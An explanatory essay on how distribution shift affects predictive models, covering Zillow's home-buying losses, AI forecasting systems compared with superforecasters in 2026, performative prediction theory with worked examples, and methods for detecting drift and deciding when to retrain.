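Zillow, a US property website, has published automatic estimates of home values since 2006. In 2018 it started buying homes through a programme called Zillow Offers. It made owners a quick cash offer, carried out light repairs and tried to resell within a few months.

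In the third quarter of 2021 Zillow bought 9,680 homes and sold 3,032. That November it announced it was closing its home-buying programme, wrote down the value of its homes by $304 million and said it would cut about a quarter of its staff. The chief executive, Rich Barton, told investors that home prices had proved much harder to forecast than the company had expected.

The shift behind this was a slowdown in the growth of US home prices, which had been rising by nearly 20% a year in the summer of 2021. Prices did not fall, but margins in this business are thin, so slower growth was enough to cause losses. Suppose a company pays $300,000 for a house, expects prices to rise by 1.5% a month, and sells after four months with costs of $15,000. It expects to get about $318,400 and make $3,400. If prices rise by only 0.5% a month, it gets about $306,000 and loses $9,000.

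But part of the problem would have existed even in a steady market. Suppose an algorithm values 100 similar-looking homes at $300,000 each. Half are worth $280,000, perhaps because of damp or a noisy neighbour, and the other half are worth $320,000, so the valuations are right on average. But the owners know what their homes are worth, and only those with $280,000 homes accept the offer. The company buys 50 homes and loses $20,000 on each, or $1 million in total.

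This is also a distribution shift, since the homes Zillow bought were not a random sample of the homes it could test its estimates on. Zillow's buying caused the shift, not the passage of time, so retraining on newer sales of ordinary homes would not remove it. Outsiders can't tell how much of Zillow's loss came from this shift.

Management decisions mattered too. Journalists reported at the time that managers had raised offers so that Zillow could buy more homes and catch up with a rival, Opendoor. In October Zillow had already paused new purchases because it could not find enough workers to repair the homes it owned. Each repair delay meant that a price forecast had to hold for longer.

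Opendoor bought homes in the same market that autumn and took no comparable write-down, so the slowdown alone cannot explain what happened at Zillow. Opendoor was also vulnerable to shifts, and lost $928 million in one quarter of 2022 after interest rates had risen steeply.

### AI forecasters in 2026

Google's model and Zillow's algorithms each did one narrow job. If the stable-world principle holds for complex models in general, it should also hold for AI systems that answer questions about elections, wars, court cases and prices. Researchers can test this by comparing those systems with good human forecasters. The best known are the superforecasters, people with exceptional records in forecasting tournaments. A 2015 study, described in the Hindustan Times, found that superforecasters looking 300 days ahead could distinguish events that would happen from those that wouldn't as reliably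 as ordinary forecasters looking 60 days ahead.

The main comparison is ForecastBench, run by the Forecasting Research Institute. Half of its questions come from data series such as share prices and conflict records, and the other half from prediction markets and forecasting sites. Epoch AI points out that no model can have learned the answers in training, because the outcomes are unknown when the questions are asked.

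Scoring starts from the Brier score, (p − o)², where p is the forecast probability and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. A forecast of 80% costs 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't. ForecastBench adjusts the average score B for the difficulty of the questions and converts it into an index,

(1 − √B) × 100

on which perfect foresight gives 100 and always answering 50% gives 50.

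In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems had become statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. Cassi AI's system ranked highest, followed closely by systems from xAI and Google DeepMind. In tests of equal accuracy, the p-value was 0.41 for Cassi's system and between 0.14 and 0.16 for the others. These high p-values mean that the tests found no clear difference, but they don't prove that there is none. The institute describes the results as more consistent with parity than with AI being better.

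On September 5 the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal forecasting contest, had its first AI winner. Other AI systems came second and fifth. The questions included the price of Brent crude oil and whether a hantavirus outbreak on a ship would spread beyond the passengers. According to the Hindustan Times, Jeffrey Liang built the winning system in less than 150 hours for a couple of thousand dollars, and it beat four start-ups that had raised more than $15 million between them.

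### Why these systems cope better with change

Cassi's system first breaks a question into smaller ones and writes search queries for them. It retrieves current documents and filters them for relevance and recency. Several language models then produce forecasts, and another model examines their reasoning and gives the final probability. Most leading systems follow some version of this plan, and some add private data. Mantic, for example, uses paywalled datasets.

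Averaging several forecasts cancels some of their separate mistakes, which lowers the variance in the formula above. Averaging helps only if the forecasts are good. In a Metaculus tournament in summer 2026, a team of the ten best AI systems did almost as well as professional human forecasters, while a team of all 274 clearly lost to them.

Google's flu model had a single input, the share of searches that matched its queries, and a fixed relation between that input and its estimate. When the meaning of a search changed, the model could not detect the change from that input. A language model that reads the news can learn that the papers are full of flu stories and that worried people are searching. Because this information is now part of the input, much of what would be concept drift for the flu model is only an unfamiliar input for the language model, which can often handle it by ordinary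 reasoning. The language model's weights are frozen too, but the documents it retrieves are current, and builders can swap in a newer model every few months.

Speed is also an advantage. *Tetlock Among the Machines*, an essay in Telling the Future, estimates that a language model can do in half an hour research that would take the essay's author a week. The author works with the forecasting company Preseen, whose system read election results in Amharic from the files of Ethiopia's electoral board for one question. The author doubted such systems a year earlier but now thinks they are close to the best humans.

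It is less clear how much the added machinery contributes. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* cites a Metaculus estimate that it adds about as much as nine months of progress in the underlying models. Liang won at low cost, which suggests that expensive machinery, at least, isn't essential.

These systems still use some of Gigerenzer's advice. Metaculus runs its own AI forecasters for comparison and instructs them to give extra weight to the status quo because "the world changes slowly most of the time", which is close to the rule that beat Google Flu Trends. But the 2026 results contradict the stronger claim that complex models have nothing to offer under uncertainty. Few algorithms are more complex than an ensemble of large language models, and questions about wars and elections are among the most ill-defined in forecasting.

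### Is the human benchmark fair?

The superforecasters on ForecastBench made their predictions in July 2024. The AI systems have answered different, later questions. The institute uses a statistical adjustment to account for the difference, but says the adjustment becomes less reliable over time.

Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that this makes the human benchmark a snapshot from 2024. Good Judgment has a commercial interest because it sells superforecasters' forecasts, but the objection has merit. The 2024 participants worked largely alone and hardly revised their forecasts, whereas superforecasters normally discuss and update theirs, and earlier trials had found that teams beat individuals. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* adds that the participants faced many questions under severe time pressure.

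Metaculus runs a better-controlled contest. Ten professional forecasters and the AI systems answer the same questions in the same months, and the systems can't see the professionals' answers. In the spring 2026 round, according to Metaculus, the professionals led by 1.25 points a question over 99 questions, with a 95% confidence interval from a lead of 4.87 to a deficit of 2.37. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives the figures for the latest round, where a negative score means that the professionals did better.

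| Season | Score of the AI team against the professionals | Clear win for the professionals? |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

There was no steady improvement for the first four seasons, and then most of the gap disappeared. Individual people still have an edge. Nine of the ten professionals beat every AI system in the spring, and four did so in the summer.

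The professionals stayed narrowly ahead of AI in the same summer that AI won the Metaculus Cup. Both results were possible because the Cup is open to anyone, so its entrants are not necessarily the best forecasters in the world.

Good Judgment's *The Hype and the Evidence about AI Forecasting* also responds to the Metaculus results, arguing that Metaculus professionals are not superforecasters because superforecasting is a team process. A contest between teams of superforecasters and current AI systems, on the same questions at the same time, would settle the matter. The Forecasting Research Institute announced a new superforecaster round for autumn 2026, but no results had appeared by early December.

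### Copying the market

For each question from a prediction market, ForecastBench shows its participants the market price from ten days before their forecasts are due. A price of 36 cents for a contract that pays a dollar corresponds to a probability of about 36%, so a system can score well by repeating the price. GPT-4.5, an older model, more or less did this. Its forecasts correlated at 0.994 with the prices it was given, and 26 of its 122 answers matched them exactly.

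In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) calculated the score a forecaster would get by simply copying the market price. On the market questions in August 2026, that score was 70.9 on the index, compared with 75.6 for the superforecasters and 76.6 for Cassi's system. ForecastBench's simple baseline models typically scored 68.1 when they were given the price, so they would have done better to copy it. Without the price they scored 51.5, barely above the score for always answering 50%.

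Of 527 entries, 442 did significantly worse than the market price they had been shown, and none did demonstrably better once Dominus corrected for the number of tests. Two entries, Cassi's system and the median superforecaster, looked better than the market before that correction. Dominus estimates that about 90 entries could have no true advantage or disadvantage, and chance alone would make roughly two of those look better than the market.

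Other people had also singled them out weeks earlier, so it is reasonable to test those two on their own. Tested this way, both beat the price (p = 0.004 and p = 0.017). The strength of this evidence depends on whether one accepts testing them separately. Either way, the result gives no reason to rank the humans above the machines, because the superforecasters also saw the prices and some mentioned using them.

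This slightly supports Gigerenzer's principle, because copying a price is a rule with one cue and it beat more than four fifths of the entries. But the price is the product of a great deal of research by other people, some of whom now use AI.

Good Judgment also cites a *Financial Times* test on interest-rate decisions by the US central bank. An AI system did about as well as the market and relied heavily on market prices in its explanations. Superforecasters had been more confident than the market that rates would fall in September 2025, and they were right. The bank has only eight scheduled meetings a year, so such a test covers very few cases.

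### Questions about policy and the distant future

Most of the questions so far ask whether something will happen within a few months, but governments more often want to know what would happen if they took some action. According to Astral Codex Ten, the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems on conditional questions about a year ago, and the systems did significantly worse than on ordinary questions. One example of a conditional question is how an election win for one party would affect the chance of a stock-market crash. Researchers at the institute expect gradual improvement and think the systems still trail the best superforecasters.

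Even a correct conditional forecast may not answer the policy question. A recession might be more likely if the opposition wins only because voters turn to the opposition when the economy is already weak. Lucas's point also applies here, because an AI system could forecast next year's inflation very well under the present policy and still be wrong about the effect of a new one. Real history can't be replayed, so the institute's researchers are trying out Freeciv, a computer game about building civilisations, where they can reload a saved game, change one thing and see what follows. Whether skill at this carries over to real countries is an open question.

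Hardly anyone has tested long-range AI forecasts, because competent AI forecasters are too new. The Metaculus Cup covers only four months. Yann Riviere, a forecaster at Mantic, thinks human judgement still has an edge on forecasts that span years.

Both human and machine forecasters have predicted AI progress poorly. In summer 2026, leading forecasters gave AI a 5% chance of solving one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics that year, and it solved one. These forecasters usually start from how often something has happened before and adjust a little, which works badly when the rate of change is rising. Some experts quoted by Astral Codex Ten are less worried. They treat the many underestimates as a single large miss, because advances in different AI abilities tend to come together.

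Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see a "growing chasm" between what AI achieves on tasks with easily checked results and on open-ended ones. Their first evidence comes from AI research, where expert reviewers firmly rejected papers written by AI agents. Forecasting falls between the two kinds of task. Researching a forecast is open-ended, but each question eventually has a definite answer, and developers can replay old questions with old news to see which changes to a system would have helped. Nobody can use this method to score a judgement about which questions a government should ask. Good Judgment found in its own trials that AI systems wrote ambiguous questions and assumed there was data where none existed, though Shevlane says the most advanced systems now formulate their own questions.

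## Customers, who change and who respond to the model

Companies that use models to set loan terms or choose which videos to show face two sources of shift. Their customers and products change for outside reasons, as electorates and economies do. The customers whose behaviour the model predicts also respond to it, because its decisions affect them directly every day. An election forecast, by contrast, usually has little effect on who wins.

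### What changes for a shop

Suppose an online shop uses one model to recommend products and another to answer customers' questions. A new product is an unfamiliar input for both, which is covariate shift. If the shop cuts its return period from 60 days to 30, the right answer to "Can I return this after six weeks?" changes from yes to no. This is concept drift, unless the model receives the current policy along with the question. Changes in wording, such as a new nickname for a product, are mostly covariate shift. Changes in taste are concept drift, because a customer with the same browsing history now wants something else.

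The customers can also be different people from one month to the next. Twitter's *Improving engagement on digital ads with delayed feedback* (2019) reports that the company's advertising models quickly go out of date because the audience changes and new users and ads constantly arrive.

Prices can change so fast that training on old data harms a model. *Learning Cheap and Novel Flight Itineraries* (2018) compared versions of a flight-search model trained on different numbers of days of fares. Adding days helped at first, made less difference between three and seven days, and then made the model worse. A model retrained every day also beat one trained only once.

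### Language models with unfamiliar users

Wording and the mix of users matter for language models too. Seegmiller and Preum (2026), in *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, studied both with WildChat, a collection of a million requests that people sent to OpenAI's models between April 2023 and May 2024. They kept only the first prompt and reply from each English conversation, which left 479,000 pairs. They divided these pairs in three ways: into 12 consecutive periods, into eight groups of users by how early they joined and how much they wrote, and into nine places such as California, Paris and Tokyo.

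This gave 192 settings in which a model trained on one part of the data answered prompts from another. The researchers fine-tuned three open models, with 7 to 14 billion parameters, on each of 27 training sets, which made 81 models. They compared each one with a model fine-tuned from the same base model on the same amount of data, taken from the same source as the test prompts. GPT-4o judged the two models' answers to 100 prompts per setting and could declare a tie.

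| Difference between training and test | Similarity of the prompts | Shifted model lost | Shifted model won |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 0.54 | 44% | 37% |
| User group | 0.61 | 87% | 2% |
| Place | 0.05 | 88% | 1% |

The similarity score, called MAUVE, runs from 0 to 1, and random samples from the whole collection scored 0.96 against each other.

The "73% average loss" in the paper's abstract is the average share of comparisons that the shifted model lost. It does not measure how much worse the losing answers were. For shifts over time, the disadvantage was small. The older model lost about 54% of the comparisons, excluding ties.

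The results for user groups are harder to explain, because prompts from different groups were slightly more similar than prompts from different periods, yet a model trained on the wrong group almost always lost. The experimental design explains part of this difference. In the tests over time, the newer model trained on everything up to the test period. If the older model's data stopped at period 2 and the test prompts came from period 5, about half of the newer model's training prompts also came from periods 0 to 2. In the other tests, the two models trained on entirely different groups or places.

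Near-copies may also have helped the rival models. Some heavy users repeatedly sent the same template with small changes, so a rival trained on their group may have had almost the same prompt in its training data. The study was meant to cover only English, but one of its sample prompts from Paris is in French, so part of the gap between places may be due to language.

When Seegmiller and Preum read 90 pairs of prompts themselves, they found that later prompts tended to be longer and contain more instructions about format. The 14-billion-parameter model did no better under these shifts than the smaller ones. The study did not test the far larger general-purpose models that most people now use. Its results matter most to a company that fine-tunes a small model on its current customers' messages and then expands into a new country.

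### What an outdated advertising model costs

Advertising companies can measure precisely how much worse a stale model performs, because they record billions of clicks. *Long-History User Transformers for Real-Time Ad Ranking* (Ovchinnikov, Smirnov and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at Yandex, the Russian search company, that predicts whether a person will click on an ad. A large network condenses up to 8,192 items from a user's history into a short numerical summary, which the system stores. When the user opens a page, a smaller network combines the summary with the user's latest actions.

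Both the stored summaries and the networks' weights can go out of date. The deployed version of the new system improved the predictions of Yandex's existing ad-ranking model by 11.7 points on desktop search ads, on a scale based on prediction error per click. In separate tests, summaries that were five days old reduced the gain by 0.38 points, and weights that were six months old reduced it by 3.40 points.

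Ovchinnikov and colleagues conclude that regular retraining is much more important than refreshing the summaries often, but they compared summaries that were five days old with weights that were six months old. The old summaries reduced performance by about 0.08 points per day of lag and the old weights by about 0.02, so the weights seem to age more slowly. The weights caused a larger total loss because they were so much older.

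Ploshkin, Stepanov and colleagues (2026), in *X-split Argus*, isolated the effect of outdated weights in a similar system. They kept every user's history and summary up to date and tested weights whose training data had ended zero to four days earlier. At its best, the new model's prediction error was 0.81% lower than that of the production system it was meant to replace. This advantage shrank by about 0.05 percentage points a day. At that rate, it would disappear in just over two weeks, but the test was too short to confirm this. Days that were harder to predict are unlikely to explain the decline on their own, because both systems were tested on the same days. The company now fine-tunes the model daily.

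The AI forecasters that rival superforecasters also have frozen weights, but they stay useful because they are given current news. Current user histories were not enough to keep the ad model useful. A history shows what a user has done lately, but the weights determine what it implies about clicks on a particular ad, and many of the ads are new.

Some advertising models may become outdated even faster. *Addressing Delayed Feedback for Continuous Training with Neural Networks in CTR prediction* (2019) reports that at Twitter, a delay of just five minutes in updating a model could seriously harm its performance.

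### Empty shelves in March 2020

The start of the COVID-19 pandemic changed customers' behaviour almost everywhere at once. Instacart, a US grocery delivery company, uses a model to predict whether a shop will have an item in stock. From mid-March 2020 the predictions became less and less accurate. Fortune (2020) reported that the accuracy of a measure of how many items Instacart's shoppers found in stores fell from 93% to 61%, and that engineers realised from this drop that they had to retrain the model.

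Instacart blamed supply disruptions and labour shortages, which made stock levels change too quickly for the model. Flour on the shelf in the morning had presumably been good evidence that there would be some in the afternoon. Once people began stockpiling, it became much weaker evidence, which is an example of concept drift.

The company also began running the model twice as often, according to Instacart's *How It's Made*. Running the same model more often gives it more recent information about the shelves, while retraining changes what it predicts from that information. A company needs to do both when stock levels change faster and also follow a new pattern.

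Banks had similar trouble. *The impact of Covid on machine learning and data science* (Bholat, Gharbawi and Thew, 2020) describes a Bank of England survey in which about 35% of banks said the pandemic had made their machine-learning models perform worse, according to Finextra. The banks judged their own models, so a bank that had not checked them could have missed a decline.

### Customers who adapt to the model

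Unlike the shoppers who emptied the shelves in the Instacart example, some customers change what they do because of a model. Podimata (2025), in *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning*, gives the example of people who open extra credit accounts to improve their credit scores before applying for a loan. A fraudster whose large card payments keep failing can try smaller ones. A seller who learns that a marketplace ranks products by their titles can fill the titles with popular search terms.

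Podimata distinguishes two ways people adapt to a model. Gaming changes the inputs but not the true answer, while improvement changes both. A student who moves to another school only to get a better class ranking is gaming the admissions system, while one who studies harder becomes a better candidate. Shortcuts are especially easy to game because people can change the cue without changing what makes the answer right.

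Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2021), in *Performative Prediction*, modelled such behaviour in a credit-scoring simulation. Let x be something that a loan applicant can change, such as the number of open credit lines, and let θ be the weight that the bank's model gives it, so that each unit of x adds θ to the applicant's risk score. Changing x to x′ costs the applicant (x′ − x)² / 2ε, where a larger ε means that changes are cheaper. The applicant chooses the x′ that minimises

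θx′ + (x′ − x)² / 2ε

and the solution is x′ = x − εθ. If ε is 2 and the weight is 0.5, the applicant lowers x by 1. If the bank doubles the weight, the applicant lowers x by 2. The more heavily a bank relies on a feature, the more applicants change it.

If all applicants lowered x by the same amount, the bank could correct for it. But some people can change a feature more easily than others, so the same value of x may belong to a safe borrower who left it alone or to a risky one who lowered it. This makes x less useful for telling them apart.

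Predictions can also affect people who aren't trying to influence the model. *Performative Prediction: Past and Future* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023), a survey of the field, contrasts two cases. If a video site predicts that a visitor will like a video, it displays the video prominently, which makes the visitor more likely to watch it, so the prediction is self-fulfilling. If a navigation service predicts light traffic on a road, drivers switch to that road and fill it up, so the prediction turns out wrong.

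### Performative prediction

Perdomo and colleagues drop the usual assumption that the data come from one unchanging distribution. In their theory, a model with weights θ produces its own distribution D(θ) of inputs and outcomes. The expected loss of a model on the data that result from deploying it is its performative risk,

PR(θ) = E over Z ~ D(θ) of ℓ(Z; θ)

where Z is a case with its outcome and ℓ is the loss. Changing θ now has two effects: it changes the predictions, and it changes the cases on which those predictions have to work.

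As a result, a model can be good in two different senses. A model θ_PS is performatively stable if no other model would do better on the data that θ_PS produces:

θ_PS = the θ that minimises E over Z ~ D(θ_PS) of ℓ(Z; θ)

A company that retrains a stable model gets the same model back. A model θ_PO is performatively optimal if it has the lowest performative risk, which means comparing every model on the data that it would itself produce:

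θ_PO = the θ that minimises E over Z ~ D(θ) of ℓ(Z; θ)

Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the difference with a biased coin, and their formulas also fit a hypothetical video site. Without the site's influence, viewers finish 70% of comedies and 30% of documentaries. The site predicts completion rates of 50% + θ for comedies and 50% − θ for documentaries, and its predictions affect what it promotes. This promotion raises the true completion rate for comedies by 0.2θ and lowers the rate for documentaries by the same amount.

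The stable value of θ is 0.2 / (1 − 0.2) = 0.25. The site then predicts that viewers will finish 75% of comedies, which matches the share they actually finish. The optimal value is 0.2 / (1 − 0.4), or about 0.33, at which the site predicts 83% for comedies but viewers finish only 77%. The expected squared error is still lower, at 0.183 instead of 0.188, because the stronger promotion makes viewers more predictable, and this reduces the error by more than the biased predictions increase it.

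### When retraining settles down

Suppose a company keeps retraining its model on the latest data. The average outcome is 10 + s × prediction, where s measures how strongly the prediction influences the outcome. Because the model makes a single prediction for everyone and training minimises squared error, each new prediction equals the average outcome under the previous one.

| | s = 0.5 | s = 1.2 | s = −0.5 |
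|---|---|---|---|
| Starting prediction | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| After one retraining | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| After two | 15 | 22 | 5 |
| After three | 17.5 | 36.4 | 7.5 |
| After four | 18.75 | 53.7 | 6.25 |
| Eventually | 20 | no limit | 6.67 |

When s is 0.5, the predictions approach 20, which is stable because 10 + 0.5 × 20 = 20. When s is 1.2, each retraining changes the prediction by more than the last one did, so the predictions grow without limit. When s is negative, the prediction is self-defeating, as with traffic. Successive predictions overshoot in alternate directions, but they still settle if the influence is weak enough. In all three cases, an analyst who ignored the model's influence would see the outcome drift even though nothing outside had changed.

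The central theorem of Perdomo and colleagues extends this pattern to models with many weights. It uses three quantities:

- The sensitivity ε limits how much the data respond to the model. If two models differ by a distance r in their weights, the distributions they produce differ by at most εr. The theorem measures the difference between distributions by the earth mover's distance, the least average distance that cases must move to turn one distribution into the other.
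- The smoothness β limits how quickly the slope of the loss changes when the data or the weights change.
- The strong convexity γ is a minimum for how sharply the loss curves upwards around its lowest point.

If ε < γ/β, repeated retraining converges to a single stable model from any starting point. The proof compares what happens after deploying two models whose weights are a distance r apart.

1. By the definition of sensitivity, the two resulting sets of data differ by at most εr.
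2. Smoothness means that this difference changes the slope of the average loss by at most βεr.
3. Strong convexity means that the slope rises by at least γ for every unit of distance from the lowest point. The lowest points for the two sets of data are therefore at most (εβ/γ)r apart.

So retraining brings any two models closer together whenever εβ/γ is below 1. One of the two can be the stable model, which retraining leaves unchanged. After k rounds, the distance from a starting model θ₀ to the stable one has shrunk to at most

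(εβ/γ)ᵏ × ‖θ₀ − θ_PS‖

For squared error, β and γ are both 2, and in the example ε is the absolute value of s. The theorem therefore requires s to lie between −1 and 1. When s is 0.5, the distance from 20 halves each time, from 20 to 10 to 5 to 2.5.

Perdomo and colleagues show that retraining may never settle if any one of the assumptions fails. Suppose that drivers avoid a road when an app forecasts at least a 50% chance of a jam, and jam the road when the forecast is lower. An arbitrarily small change in the forecast can then reverse the outcome, so no finite ε can bound the drivers' response. Retraining switches back and forth between predicting a jam and predicting none, and no stable model exists.

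They also prove that stable and optimal models are at most 2Lε/γ apart, where L limits how quickly the loss changes with the data, so the two are close when influence is weak. This result also requires strong convexity. The loss of a deep neural network is generally not strongly convex in its weights, so neither guarantee applies directly to most of the large models that companies use.

### Retraining under strong influence

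A recommendation system may influence what people watch more than the videos' own merits do. In July 2026, Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, proved that retraining can converge even then, as long as part of the outcome does not depend on the model. Hardt calls this part the stable signal. In the main example, the outcome is how long people watch a video, and the stable signal is the video's quality. The average watch time for video x is

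a·q(x) + s·h(x)

where q(x) is its quality, h(x) is the deployed model's prediction, and a and s are the strengths of the two effects. The coefficient s has the same role as in the table.

One way to make retraining converge is regularisation, a penalty on large predictions. Instead of minimising squared error alone, the company minimises squared error plus δ times the square of the prediction. Each retraining then produces

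new prediction = (a·q(x) + s × old prediction) / (1 + δ)

The predictions converge whenever the size of s is below 1 + δ, so a company can make them converge for any fixed influence by choosing a large enough penalty. If s is 1.2 and δ is 0.5, the predictions for a video whose quality contributes 10 minutes start at 6.7, 12 and 16.3 minutes and approach 33.3 minutes.

But the final predictions are too low. When the site predicts 33.3 minutes, people watch for 10 + 1.2 × 33.3 = 50. A video whose quality contributes 5 minutes ends up with a prediction of 16.7 and a true watch time of 25. Regularised retraining here still ranks the better video first and gets the ratio between the two right, but it underestimates how long people watch. Its predictions are good enough for choosing what to show, but not for setting a price.

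The other method is normalisation. After each retraining, the company rescales all the predictions so that their overall size stays fixed. Hardt proves that the predictions converge to the ranking given by the stable signal for any positive s, unless they start out exactly opposite to it. A measure of the remaining error, based on the angle between the predictions and the signal, is multiplied by at most s / (a + s) each round. If the model accounts for 90% of the combined strength and quality for 10%, that factor is 0.9, and the error is guaranteed to fall by 90% within 22 rounds. That is about three weeks with daily retraining and almost two years with monthly retraining.

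A company could work out how strong its influence is from two retrainings, even if its predictions never settle. In the unregularised example with s = 1.2, the first retraining raises the prediction by 10 and the second raises it by 12, and dividing 12 by 10 gives s. This works only if nothing else changes in the meantime, which is rare with customers.

These results also assume that data is unlimited and that the site keeps showing every kind of video at least occasionally, because a site that stops showing a video gets no more evidence about its quality. The guarantee about ranking also requires the model's influence to be equally strong for every video. Suppose quality contributes 10 minutes for one video and 8 for another, but s is 0.2 for the first and 0.6 for the second. Without a penalty, retraining settles at 10 / 0.8 = 12.5 minutes for the better video and 8 / 0.4 = 20 for the worse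 one, so the worse video ranks higher.

The stable signal can be something other than quality, such as a misleading preview picture that attracts clicks wherever it appears. Hardt extends the argument to language models that train partly on their own output.

### Customers who respond slowly

Perdomo and colleagues assume that customers respond fully to each new model and that earlier models have no lasting effect. In their theory, deploying the same model twice must produce the same data, which rules out outside changes, such as new products or a pandemic, and habits formed under earlier models.

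Brown, Hod and Kalemaj (2022), in *Performative Prediction in a Stateful World*, let the next distribution depend on the current one as well as on the model. In one of their examples, which also uses squared error, retraining converges only if the sensitivity is below ½. The limit would be 1 if the next distribution depended only on the model.

For example, suppose the next outcome is 10 + 0.6 × prediction + 0.6 × previous outcome. Without the last term, which represents memory, the prediction's influence of 0.6 would be harmless. But retraining sets the prediction equal to the previous outcome, so the two coefficients add up to 1.2 and the outcomes follow the same path as before: 10, 22, 36.4. Waiting for customers to settle before each retraining would not help here, because a one-unit rise in the prediction would eventually raise the outcome by 0.6 + 0.36 + 0.216 + ..., or 1.5 units.

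Customers also learn about a new model at different speeds. Brown and colleagues consider several groups, where the first reacts to the current model, the second to the previous one, and so on. A company can retrain every round or wait until every group has caught up. In this setting, both approaches converge at similar rates, but waiting requires fewer retrainings. Until they catch up, the slower groups are still adapting to a model the company has already replaced. Loan applicants who hear late about a new scoring rule may lose out to better-informed applicants who are no more likely to repay.

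Real applicants rarely know the full rule. Podimata notes that researchers have proposed various models of partial knowledge, but none has become standard.

### Accurate predictions can still harm customers

A stable model is the best available for the data it produces, but a different model might have produced better outcomes for customers. Perdomo and colleagues give the example of a bank that charges a higher interest rate to an applicant it considers risky, which makes the loan harder to repay. Suppose the chance of default is 10% plus half the chance the bank predicts. This is the earlier example with s = 0.5, in percentages, so retraining settles at a prediction of 20%. That prediction is correct, but half the defaults happen because it led the bank to charge higher interest rates.

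Aiming for the optimal model instead of a stable one would not necessarily protect customers. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner point out that a company can reduce its performative risk by learning what its customers are like or by steering them towards behaviour that is easier to predict. The optimal model for the video site steered viewers towards comedies and away from documentaries, and the site's error went down whether or not the viewers were happier.

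The bank could not detect the problem from its own records. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare a stable model to an echo chamber, because the data it produces never contradict it. Everyone with a predicted risk of 20% pays the higher rate, and 20% of them default. The bank would have to offer some of them the lower rate to learn how many would repay at that rate.

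## Detecting a shift and deciding when to retrain

Most shifts show up in either the inputs a model receives or its errors. The inputs are available immediately but are only indirect evidence about accuracy, while errors measure accuracy directly but may take years to appear. Some shifts are harder to detect. For example, a bank whose interest rates cause some of the defaults it predicts will find nothing wrong in its records. Even when a shift is certain, retraining may cost more than it saves.

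### Comparing new inputs with old ones

The simplest check looks at one input at a time. Suppose 40% of a lender's past applicants earned less than $50,000, and 55% of this month's applicants do. The gap at $50,000 is 15 percentage points. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test uses the largest such gap at any income,

Z = max over z of |F_old(z) − F_new(z)|

where F(z) is the share of applicants who earn z or less. With 1,000 applicants in each sample, chance alone would produce a gap of more than about 6 points less than 5% of the time, so a gap of 15 points is clear evidence of a shift.

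Testing each of a model's 400 inputs separately at the 5% level would raise about 20 false alarms even if nothing had changed. *Failing Loudly* (Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton, 2018), a comparison of detection methods on image data, uses the Bonferroni correction, which counts a result only if its p-value is below 0.05/K, where K is the number of tests. This keeps the chance of any false alarm at 5% or less, but it also makes each test less sensitive. The correction doesn't account for repetition over time, so an operator who runs all the tests every day could still expect up to about 18 false alarms a year.

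Tests of individual inputs also miss changes in how inputs combine. If incomes and debts keep their old distributions but the largest debts now belong to the poorest applicants, no test of a single input will detect the change. A classifier trained to tell old cases from new ones can detect it. The operator trains it on half of the cases and tests it on the rest. If nothing has changed, it will be right about half the time. On 1,000 test cases, evenly split between old and new, a score of 55% would be more than three standard deviations above that. An analyst can then look at the cases the classifier most confidently labels as new to see what has changed.

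Rabanser and colleagues got the best results by comparing the outputs of the model already in use. For a model that sorts pictures into ten categories, this means testing ten probabilities instead of thousands of pixels. The idea came from work on label shift, but the method also detected many other kinds of shift. It can miss a change in the inputs that leaves the distribution of outputs the same, although Rabanser and colleagues think such changes are unlikely unless an adversary designs them.

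### Two ways that input tests mislead

Tests for shifts in a model's inputs can flag changes that don't harm its performance. *When to Retrain* (Dasari, 2026) compared the first and second halves of a set of 590,000 transactions, some of them fraudulent. Of the 428 inputs, 190 shifted at a significance level of 0.001, where fewer than one would be expected to by chance. Yet the fraud model did not consistently get worse. This may be partly because the samples were so large. With 295,000 transactions in each half, a difference of about half a percentage point is significant at that level. The shifted inputs may also have had little influence on the model's output.

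Rabanser and colleagues suggest checking whether a shift is harmful by measuring the model's accuracy on the cases that the old-or-new classifier most confidently labels as new. The operator needs the right answers for those cases only, which is far fewer than a full test requires. Because these are the most unusual of the new cases, the result may make the shift look worse than it is.

The opposite problem is concept drift that leaves the inputs unchanged, as with the reader of property news in the example from Gama and colleagues. If rising interest rates make loans harder to repay, next month's applicants may have the same incomes and debts as this month's, but 8% of them will default instead of 5%. No test that looks only at the applications can detect this change.

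### Watching the errors

When the right answers arrive quickly, an operator can track the error rate and retrain once it passes a threshold. The difficulty is choosing how many recent predictions to average. A short window is noisy, and a long one reacts slowly. Bifet and Gavaldà (2007), in *Learning from time-changing data with adaptive windowing*, introduced a method called ADWIN that adjusts the length of the window to the data. The documentation of a free implementation, scikit-multiflow's *skmultiflow.drift detection.ADWIN*, describes the steps:

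1. Keep a window of recent results, for example 1 for each error and 0 for each correct prediction.
2. Cut the window at different points, and compare the average of the older part with the average of the newer part.
3. If the two averages differ by more than a threshold at any cut, report a change and discard the older part.

The window therefore grows while the error rate is steady and shrinks after a change. Bifet and Gavaldà prove limits on how often the method raises false alarms and how often it misses a change. For n₀ older and n₁ newer results, n in total, the threshold in its basic form is

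√(½ (1/n₀ + 1/n₁) ln(4n/δ))

where a smaller δ means fewer false alarms. With δ = 0.002, 600 older results and 400 newer ones, the threshold is 17 percentage points. A rise in the error rate from 5% to 11% would go unnoticed until each part contained nearly 5,000 results. Practical versions use a somewhat lower threshold, but they still need a lot of data to confirm a small change.

Tosi and Theobald report that leading drift detectors still raise many false alarms, which waste computing power on unnecessary retraining. Even a real rise in errors can be a poor reason to retrain, because the latest cases may be harder for any model. Comparing the current model with a newly trained one would show whether they are, but only after the operator has done much of the work of retraining.

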